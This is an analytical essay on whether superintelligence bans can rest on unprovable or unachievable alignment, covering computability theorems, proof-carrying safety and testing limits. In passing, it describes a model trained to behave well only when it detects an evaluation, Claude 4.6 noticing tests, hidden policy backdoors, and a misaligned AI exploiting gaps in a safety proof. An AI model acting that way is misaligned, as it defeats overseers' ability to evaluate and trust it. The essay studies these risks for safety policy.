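# Unprovable alignment and unachievable alignment as grounds for prohibiting superintelligence

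## Two different claims behind the call for a ban

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but many of the leading AI companies aim to do so within about a decade, and a growing number of people want governments to forbid it. The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and now number more than 71,000.

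Two of the reasons supporters give for a ban sound so alike that people often confuse them. Some supporters say that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence to be aligned, meaning that its goals and conduct are those its makers, or people at large, would want. Others say that no superintelligence could be aligned at all. The first claim is about what people can find out, while the second is about what can exist.

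Großmann (2026), for example, treats the two claims as one in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that alignment is "not solvable" because "constructing or certifying" a system that stays aligned across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible. But certifying a system means establishing that it is aligned, which is a separate task from building it. Two of his three bodies of evidence, the limits of formal verification and the limits of monitoring, concern certification. Only the third, that developers have to optimize imperfect stand-ins for what they want during training, concerns construction. His points about verification and monitoring, even if correct, therefore give no reason to think that an aligned system is impossible.

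### What the words mean

Most definitions of superintelligence differ only in emphasis. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, use the term for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The exception is the definition in a bill now before the US Congress, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover systems well below superintelligence in the usual sense.

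From here on, alignment means a property that a system has or lacks, whether or not anyone knows which. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the activity that aims at this property, namely creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behavior, goals and values. People seriously disagree about whose intentions and which values should count, and Großmann spends the first third of his argument on this dispute. Both claims about alignment assume some answer to it, since nobody can prove or achieve alignment with an unspecified target.

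Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. A system with bad goals is under control if people can switch it off, and even a system with excellent goals is not under control if nobody can. Published definitions differ on this point. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the "control problem" and related concepts, some of which require machines that stay strictly under human control, while others require machines that won't want to do bad things. The signatories of the 2025 statement ask for consensus on safety and controllability, and the statement does not use the word "aligned".

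A proof is a formal derivation, from stated assumptions, that a system meets a specification, which is a precise description of the behavior its makers want. Even a correct proof can fall short of alignment in two ways. First, the specification may leave out something people care about. Engineers treat this as a separate question, and the glossary of Bengio and colleagues distinguishes "did I build the system right?" from "did I build the right system?" Second, the assumptions may be false. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Suppose someone proves, from a computer's circuit diagram, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. In an attack called rowhammer, which works on real machines, an attacker can still flip cell 2 by rapidly rewriting cells 1 and 3 on either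 side of it, because physical memory leaks electrically in ways the diagram leaves out.

To show that a system is aligned is to give evidence that meets a set standard, which can be proof or something much weaker. A prohibition is a legal rule against developing or deploying a given kind of system. It can be permanent, or it can have a lifting condition, which is something people would have to show or agree on before the ban ends.

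### The two claims and the four cases

With those terms the claims can be stated exactly.

- *Unprovable alignment*: nobody can establish that a superintelligence is aligned, even if it is.
- *Unachievable alignment*: no superintelligence can be aligned, or none can be built and kept so.

Each claim has a stronger and a weaker form. The claim that alignment cannot be established may mean only that it cannot be formally proved, or it may mean that no evidence of any kind could be good enough for the stakes, which is a much stronger claim. The theorems that people cite mostly concern either formal proof or a general test, meaning one procedure that gives the right answer for every program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to rule out a general test, which leaves open what someone might establish about one particular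 system. The claim that alignment is unachievable may mean that no possible machine would be aligned, or that aligned designs exist but humans will never manage to find one, build it and keep it aligned.

Something that cannot be shown to be safe may still be safe, as with an old concrete bridge whose owner has lost the drawings. Engineers normally calculate how much load a bridge can bear from the size and position of the steel inside it, which they get from the drawings. Without the drawings they can't do that calculation, even though the steel is as strong as it was before they were lost.

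Highway departments encounter bridges without plans often enough to have rules for rating them. Under the Texas procedure, TxDOT's *Assumed Load Ratings*, an engineer may rate a concrete bridge without plans if it has carried unrestricted traffic for at least four years and shows no significant distress. A simple span must not be too slender for its length, visible details must fit the specifications of the period, and the bridge must appear competently built. If its condition ratings are also good enough, the engineer may assume an operating rating of 36 tons. The bridge's owner may therefore be able to show that it is safe without being able to prove it.

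The same lost drawings could, of course, belong to a bridge with too little steel in it. That gives four cases in all.

| Case | The system itself | What people know | The bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and shown | Goals and conduct are as wanted | Evidence meets the standard | Sound, and the calculation confirms it |
| Aligned, not shown | Goals and conduct are as wanted | Evidence falls short | Sound, but the drawings are lost |
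| Misaligned and detected | Goals or conduct are not as wanted | Someone has found the fault | Weak, with cracks in plain view |
| Misaligned, undetected | Goals or conduct are not as wanted | Nobody has found the fault | Weak, with a clean surface |

The two claims differ over the second case, a system that is aligned but not shown to be. Someone who believes alignment is unachievable thinks no such system can exist, so a ban could never keep a good superintelligence from the world. Someone who believes only that alignment is unprovable has to allow that one may exist. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), who defends a version of the unprovability claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, says outright that in any formal framework rich enough to reason about such a system, some alignment properties will be true, and the system safe, yet the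 framework will contain no proof of them. On this view, a ban may forbid a system that would have done no harm.

Why not simply permit the aligned systems that lack a showing? Because from outside they can look the same as the misaligned ones that nobody has caught. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this precise. He treats alignment as a hidden property, θ, that governs how a system behaves in every possible interaction, of which any test sees only a finite number. Two systems with different hidden properties θ and θ′ are equivalent under a test if

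P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test could produce,

where P is the probability of getting those results. When the equation holds, no rule that looks only at results can separate the two systems, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Whether alignment is verifiable is then, in his phrase, "strictly epistemic": it depends on what the evidence can support and has no bearing on what the system is.

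As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same intent did not. Because he trained this behavior deliberately, the demonstration shows that such systems can exist but provides little evidence of how common they are. His theorem covers only tests of outward behavior. An evaluator who could read a system's internal workings might be able to tell apart two systems that behave the same in those tests.

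This problem has already occurred in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. The remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. Apollo had not found the model misaligned, but it could not place the model in the table. The comparison with the bridge is weaker here, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, and a bridge does not. Testing through four years of traffic is also harder to apply to superintelligence. A bridge that fails its trial kills the people on it, whereas people who worry about superintelligence fear a failure that would leave nobody to revise the rating.

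The evidence is also lopsided. One clear act of sabotage is enough to move a system into the "detected" row, but no single good act can move it into the "shown" row. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) traces this to what alignment researchers have to demonstrate. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and one success is enough. Alignment researchers need evidence that hazardous behavior is absent, including behavior that a hostile user, an unfamiliar situation or the system itself might bring out under untested conditions. An aligned system could well stay in the "not shown" row for a long time, even if its alignment can eventually be shown.

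### An unsolved problem is something else again

A third claim, easily confused with both of these, is that nobody has yet proved the alignment problem solvable. Yampolskiy argued this in 2020 about the control problem. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the problem can be solved, even in principle. He also wrote that computer scientists usually check that a problem is not of an unsolvable kind before they put resources into it. This is a fair criticism of a field of research, not of any particular system, and it would no longer apply if somebody published such an argument.

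Yampolskiy then argues that the problem is unsolvable, and that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe. This stronger claim needs its own argument, because the lack of a proof that something can be done is very weak evidence that it cannot. He quotes Yudkowsky's point that saying nobody can build a friendly AI, or a flying machine, is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would disprove. Yudkowsky also noticed that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that", and admitted that all his own uses had been of the second sort. It is useful to ask which sense people mean when they call alignment impossible.

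What researchers know about alignment and whether a given system is aligned can vary independently. One contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* takes "possible in principle" to mean that a thing exists among the mathematical possibilities, whether or not humans can find it. A proof that alignment is possible in that sense might not show a company how to build an aligned system, and it would not establish whether the system the company already runs is aligned. A laboratory with no general solution could also build an aligned superintelligence by luck, without knowing why it had turned out well.

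Much of the support for a ban rests on the claim that alignment is unsolved, which doesn't require it to be unsolvable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than twenty years, wants all AI development to stop until someone solves it. In a statement to a US Senate forum, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said humanity was "nowhere near solving" the problem, but he was hopeful that it is solvable in principle, given a large effort that might take generations. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who is much more optimistic about recent progress, also distinguishes a solvable problem from a solved one in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

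This camp doesn't ask for proof either. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that AI does not have to be provably safe, because such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and would not be worth the effort anyway. They thus accept the weaker form of unprovable alignment but do not base their case on it. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would very probably be misaligned, and that the result would be human extinction. This forecast about current techniques could be right even if aligned designs exist and people will one day learn to recognize them.

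The claims support bans of different strength and length. If alignment is unachievable, no research could ever meet a requirement to achieve it before the ban is lifted, so the natural ban is a permanent one. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If alignment is only unprovable, the length of the ban depends on the standard of evidence that lawmakers choose. If the problem is merely unsolved, the ban can end when it is solved. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty of this last kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and think the halt might last decades.

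The two claims also differ in what would refute them. A method that could correctly certify even one aligned superintelligence would refute the claim that alignment is unprovable. A single aligned superintelligence would disprove the claim that alignment is unachievable, although nobody would know this unless they could tell that the system was aligned.

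## What it means that alignment cannot be proven

When people say that nobody can prove a superintelligence to be aligned, they may mean any of four things:

- No general test exists, so no single procedure gives the right answer for every program.
- The system is aligned, but a given formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, contains no proof that it is.
- A proof or a complete check is possible, but it would take more computation than anyone has.
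- A proof exists, but it covers a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and the real world may not match the model.

The claims about general tests, formal systems and computation rest on well-known theorems, none of which rules out a proof about one particular superintelligence. No theorem establishes the mismatch between model and world, but the mismatch affects every machine anyone builds.

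### Why no general test exists

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the central theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as never printing the letter X, rather than properties of its code, such as being less than a page long. A property of behavior is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behavior, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the program has the property. Computer scientists call such a property undecidable.

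Alignment seems to be a property of this kind once someone has defined it precisely, assuming that at least one program has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of their 2024 paper, show what goes wrong for anyone who tries to build a general test. They begin by granting the hardest part. Suppose someone has managed to turn human values into a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns "true" whenever output o is an acceptable response to input i. A model is aligned if J accepts its output for every input it could receive. Suppose also that someone has written a verifier V, which reads the code of any model, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the model is aligned. Now build a model M′ that works like this:

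1. M′ contains a copy of V and can produce a copy of its own code. (Programmers have long written programs that print their own source, so this is less strange than it sounds.)
2. When M′ receives an input, it runs V on its own code.
3. If V's answer is "aligned", M′ gives an output that J rejects.
4. If V's answer is "misaligned", M′ gives an output that J accepts, and does so for every input.

Whatever V answers about M′ is wrong, so a verifier that is right about every program cannot exist.

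V fails on M′, which contains V's code, but a different verifier might well classify M′ correctly. No program makes every verifier fail, because an algorithm that always answers "aligned" or one that always answers "misaligned" will be right about any single program. The hard part is knowing which answer is right, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether people can find that out for one particular program.

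A verifier can also avoid this impossibility if it is allowed to reject some good programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that decides whether an AI system may adopt a proposed change to itself. The gate is sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. They construct a change that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it, so no gate can be both sound and complete. They also prove that no randomized gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every proposal. But a gate can still be sound, for example by rejecting everything. A gate that rejects the constructed change loses one real improvement and lets nothing bad through, and someone who fears extinction would gladly accept that loss.

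Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, reach a similar result by another route. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually stop when run on I. Suppose there were an algorithm Harm(R, D) that could tell whether running any program R on any input D would harm humans. Take a program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

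1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, where T can do no damage.
2. It then carries out an action that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. Harm would therefore return "true" for HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I, so we could use Harm to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, Harm cannot exist.

To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops such a machine exactly when it would do harm. But an ordinary laptop can also simulate any program, if we ignore its memory limits. A machine that can run HaltHarm might never carry out the harmful step, and whether a given superintelligence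 would do so is a question about one machine rather than about arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this. They point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence should extend to superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

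One of their illustrations has since come to support the more hopeful reading. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. Finding busy beavers is undecidable, which means no method can work for every size, and in 2016 researchers still could not analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People did this by working out arguments that fit those particular programs.

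One objection to relying on Rice's theorem is that it concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, while real computers are finite. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so in principle a verifier could follow it through all of them. Melo and colleagues reply that the verifier would have to be far larger than the computer it checks, and that checking the verifier would take something larger still. They're right about the practical difficulty, since a single megabit of memory already gives 2 to the power of a million states. But the objection does change the nature of the obstacle, because a correct brute-force check exists for a finite machine and the only problem is that it takes too much computation.

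### What a system can prove about itself

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. One of them is the statement that the system itself is consistent. Statements about the safety of programs can also be among them. Suppose a program works through all the theorems of a formal system F one by one and does something terrible if it ever finds a contradiction. If F is consistent, the program is safe, because it will never find one. But F contains no proof that the program is safe, because such a proof would amount to a proof in F that F is consistent, which Gödel ruled out.

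The same example suggests that Gödel's theorem is only a minor obstacle for engineers. Anyone who trusts F already has good reason to think the program harmless, and adding the axiom that F is consistent gives a slightly stronger system in which the proof is easy. The program also has no practical use. Gumbau Mezquita is right that some safe systems will lack a safety proof in any given framework, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect this of a useful AI designed from the start with a proof in mind.

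The limit matters more when an AI has to verify its successor. The relevant theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is that if a formal system T proves the sentence "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then also prove "0 = 1".

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider explains the consequence with two hypothetical AIs. Deep Thought 1 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and its task is to design a more advanced AI, Deep Thought 2. Suppose that both reason in T and that Deep Thought 2 will also act only on proofs. Deep Thought 1 can then prove that its successor will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is good. To approve the design, though, it must also prove that every action the successor might take is good if T contains such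 a proof. T contains no proof that its own proofs can be trusted in this general way. Deep Thought 1 could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor would face the same problem with its own successor, so each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last.

Haider infers that complete verification of such systems is logically impossible, but the theorem does not go that far. It limits what Deep Thought 1 can prove using T alone, and that limit does not apply to people outside the machine who accept T or a stronger system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the modification. The obstacle therefore comes from self-trust in general, and it becomes a practical problem when the agent upgrades itself.

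Researchers have also made progress on getting around this obstacle. The same 2013 paper reports two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that activating the next is justified, and none falls below a level of deductive strength set at the start. It also mentions the simpler option of restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science run into Löb's theorem once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements that don't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's point that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and sketches some basic conditions under which such agents would keep their properties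 over time. This work does not provide a design for a superintelligence that could safely build its own successor, but it suggests that Löb's theorem is more a constraint on design than a reason to give up.

### When checking takes too long

Even where a check exists, it may take longer than the age of the universe. Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A policy here is a rule that assigns an output to every input. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer is easy to confirm, as when one harmful input shows that a policy is unsafe. Confirming a "yes" may be very hard, because it requires ruling out every harmful input. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of them quickly.

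Yao's proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can often avoid checking them all, but a method that could quickly determine whether any policy is perfectly safe could also quickly determine whether any formula is always true.

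Yao argues that tolerating a few errors would not help, and extends the theorem to any tolerance smaller than the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have. But a policy with an error rate below that makes no errors, so the extension is equivalent to the original theorem. For sufficiently complex systems, the theorem does not cover real safety standards such as one failure in a billion, although Yao claims that these fall within the intractable range. By Yao's own formula, the tolerance below which checking is provably hard shrinks exponentially as systems become more flexible, and for a sufficiently complex system it is far below one in a billion, which leaves room for statistical testing.

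The result is also about the worst case, meaning that some policies are hard to check but many others may be easy. Yao anticipates this objection by arguing that a highly capable AI seeks out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. But an AI that seeks out edge cases only makes it important that a policy be safe on its worst input. It doesn't make the policy hard to check. Another of Yao's theorems is more worrying. It shows that someone can hide a backdoor in a policy so that finding it is as hard as breaking a strong cipher. A dishonest builder, or a misaligned AI designing its successor, could therefore deliberately produce a system that nobody can check. Inspectors could still protect themselves by refusing any system they can't check.

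Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that a verification procedure cannot have all three of the following properties.

| Property | What it requires | How to get by without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | No misaligned system gets a certificate | Score systems with an imperfect stand-in for alignment |
| Generality | Every aligned system gets a certificate, and the certificate covers all possible inputs | Certify only a limited range of inputs |
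| Tractability | The time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the system | Use exact methods that may take exponential time |

For feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, a sound and general check is NP-hard, so again nobody expects a method that is always fast. Exact tools still work in practice on networks of moderate size, for simple specifications. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out any sound and general procedure, however long it runs. Agarwal puts language models that reason step by step in this group, under idealized assumptions about their memory and precision. So the claim that any two of the properties are attainable together holds only for the simpler networks.

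Two of the theorem's conditions also contradict each other. One is that alignment depends only on what a network computes. The other is that two networks can compute exactly the same thing and yet differ in alignment. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer and rearranging their connections to match leaves every output the same, but Agarwal allows the swap to change whether the network is aligned. No notion of alignment can satisfy both conditions, so the combined theorem applies to none. However, the computational part doesn't need the second condition, and it is enough by itself to show that the three properties cannot all hold together.

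### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's paper is the most ambitious of these. It combines Rice's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and computational complexity, and then covers what happens when a system modifies itself.

For a fixed system in an infinite setting, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. For finite settings he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no general procedure can certify a system as safe on all possible finite hardware. He accepts that certifying it on one particular finite configuration is decidable, though in the worst case too slow to be practical. He compares this to chess. Because the game is finite, every position has a correct response, but nobody can search all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

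A company that runs one system on known hardware needs a certificate for that configuration only. Gumbau Mezquita's reason for asking more is that a superintelligence might change its own configuration. He therefore imagines a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes the following:

- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
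- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Given these assumptions, he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having a successor with the same safety status is a non-trivial property of a program's behavior.

He then makes the much stronger claim that even if someone already knows that a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. There, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the rule turns each program into one that gives no answer for any input other than 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that its successor won't be. The only undecidable question is which programs are safe to begin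 with.

A system might keep changing its behavior and still have a lasting certificate, as long as every permitted change preserves the property that matters. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have one therefore does not follow either. He allows for this in his discussion of engineering, where he says the theorem may no longer apply if designers limit self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. Whether a superintelligence could still be useful under such limits is an open question that computability theory cannot answer.

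### Asking the builder for the proof

All of these theorems concern an inspector who must judge every program they are given. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence doesn't have to take on that task. It can require builders to submit a proof of alignment with each program and reject any program without one. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is routine because a computer can do it line by line.

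People already prove things about individual programs. Agarwal gives the example of a sorting procedure. Its author can prove that it will sort any list, so nobody accepts it merely because it has sorted many lists correctly. Melo and colleagues suggest building AI the same way, from a finite set of parts and operations that designers have proved safe. They also describe a simpler method for any model that is certain to stop. The judge J checks each output, and the system replaces any that J rejects with a harmless default. The system is then aligned by J's standard, even if nobody understands the model inside. It may be slow, or useless if J rejects too much, and the method works only if someone has a good J.

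A system can be unpredictable in most ways and still provably stay within certain bounds. Melo and colleagues mention an image classifier whose last step forces every output to lie between 0 and 1. Its designers may not be able to predict the number it will give for a new photograph, but they can prove that it will be in that range. This answers Haider's argument, taken from a researcher named Klein, that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behavior.

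Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) turned this idea into a research programme in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" on which actions may occur, and can then require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They call this the only path to guaranteed safe and controlled general AI. They also distinguish between a world that merely turns out to be safe and one in which humanity has extremely high confidence that it is. This is close to the distinction between a system that is aligned and one that has been shown to be aligned.

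*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, develops a broader version. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

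Such guardrails provide something closer to control than to alignment. An AI with terrible goals could still propose an action and attach a valid proof that the action is safe. That may be good enough for someone who wants to avoid catastrophe, and it requires no proof about the AI's goals. A proof checker can also be a small, simple program even when the system that wrote the proof is far more capable than any human. This offers a way out of a regress described by Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on.

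In 2023 the programme's obvious weakness was the labor of writing formal proofs about software, which are long and tedious. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over that work, and AI systems now write long formal proofs that computers can check. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* cites progress in verification and language models as a reason to look again at programs that can inspect and modify themselves, which have long been hard to analyze formally. Amin argues that if every modification has to carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. This directly answers the problem of self-modification and doesn't contradict any of the theorems above.

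The method has drawbacks. An AI that may act only on proofs will have to forgo some safe actions because their proofs are too long to find or check, as Gumbau Mezquita points out. People may also be tempted to prove something easier than what they care about. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be fully reliable if it only has to evaluate a limited number of proposals by their performance over a limited time. But they also construct a series of changes that each raise this limited score while lowering the true score, so the system keeps getting worse even though the gate works correctly.

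### Proofs about a model

Many people doubt that a proof of alignment would be worth much, mainly because of the gap between proof and reality. This gap has two sources.

One obstacle to a proof is the lack of a specification. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has the judge J, and Dalrymple and colleagues need a description of which effects are acceptable, but nobody has written either for human values in general. Agarwal thinks nobody ever will, because values and intentions can't be completely formalized, and calls the statement that a system is "99% aligned" empty as long as there is no target to measure against. AI that is good at proofs helps less than one might hope, because a mathematician who gives it a conjecture has an exact statement to prove, and no such statement exists for alignment. Narrower specifications are easier to write. Engineers could state precisely that a system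 must never send data over a certain connection, and then try to prove it. Such a proof might be very valuable, but it wouldn't prove that the system is aligned.

The other source is the model of the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A proof can also fail because its model omits known physics. The rowhammer attack on computer memory, for example, exploits electrical effects that physicists already understood well, but that were missing from the designers' necessarily simplified model of the chip. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world can always fail in this way, and they quote Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are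 not certain insofar as they refer to reality.

A small example from current AI shows how this can happen even when a proof contains no mistake. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for software built around language models. One of them concerns how much small edits to a text change its numerical representation. The proof is valid, but it applies only to texts that satisfy a certain inequality. In tests, 98 to 100% of long paragraphs satisfied it, but only 20 to 30% of short queries written to cause trouble did, so the proof guaranteed nothing for most of those queries. The inequality can be checked on real texts, whereas a premise about how a superintelligence's actions would affect the whole world would be much harder to check.

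Every engineering calculation has this weakness, including the calculation of how much traffic a bridge can carry, so the weakness alone is no more a reason to ban superintelligence than to ban bridges. Unlike a bridge, though, a misaligned superintelligence could look for errors in the model used to prove it safe. Rowhammer works because attackers looked for a physical effect that the designers had ignored, and a misaligned superintelligence could search for such effects far better than those attackers did. The more a safety proof relies on guardrails around a system whose goals nobody trusts, the more important it is that the model behind the proof has no gaps.

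## What can be shown without proof

Engineers almost never prove that a thing is safe. They test it, compare it with earlier designs that worked, add a margin for error and ask a regulator to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A ban that could end only with a proof of alignment would therefore hold superintelligence to a standard that aircraft, reactors and bridges have never met. Supporters of a ban could accept a weaker standard than proof, but engineers found limits to the weaker standards long before anyone thought of applying them to AI, and some of those limits are much more severe for a superintelligence than for an airliner.

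### How much testing can show

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is known as the rule of three. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than once in 100 trials, and 3,000 support a claim of less than once in 1,000.

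Each tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as much testing, so the testing required soon becomes impossible. The best-known target in safety engineering is that a civil airliner should have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a system meets this target, its makers would have to run it without a failure for three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. The target isn't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a critical system which just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

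In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the testing needed to measure very low failure rates. The obvious one is to run many copies at once. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait for a failure is more than a million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

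Engineers can also fix each bug as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Three teams write the program separately, and the three versions vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far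 more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the others fail. Testing can't show whether the versions of a very reliable system fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, joint failures happen a thousand times more often than independence implies, and a hundred years of testing would still probably not reveal one. A developer who uses several AI models to check one another has the same problem, because models with similar training may miss the same things.

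Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing. Developers can run simulated tests of an AI quickly and in huge numbers, but someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. That often takes longer than producing the answer, and it would be especially hard for people judging a system far more capable than they are.

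Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior beliefs as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another t hours. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. Strong prior beliefs can justify the same odds after less testing, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from those beliefs. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and claims even odds on a million more must have believed roughly that before testing began.

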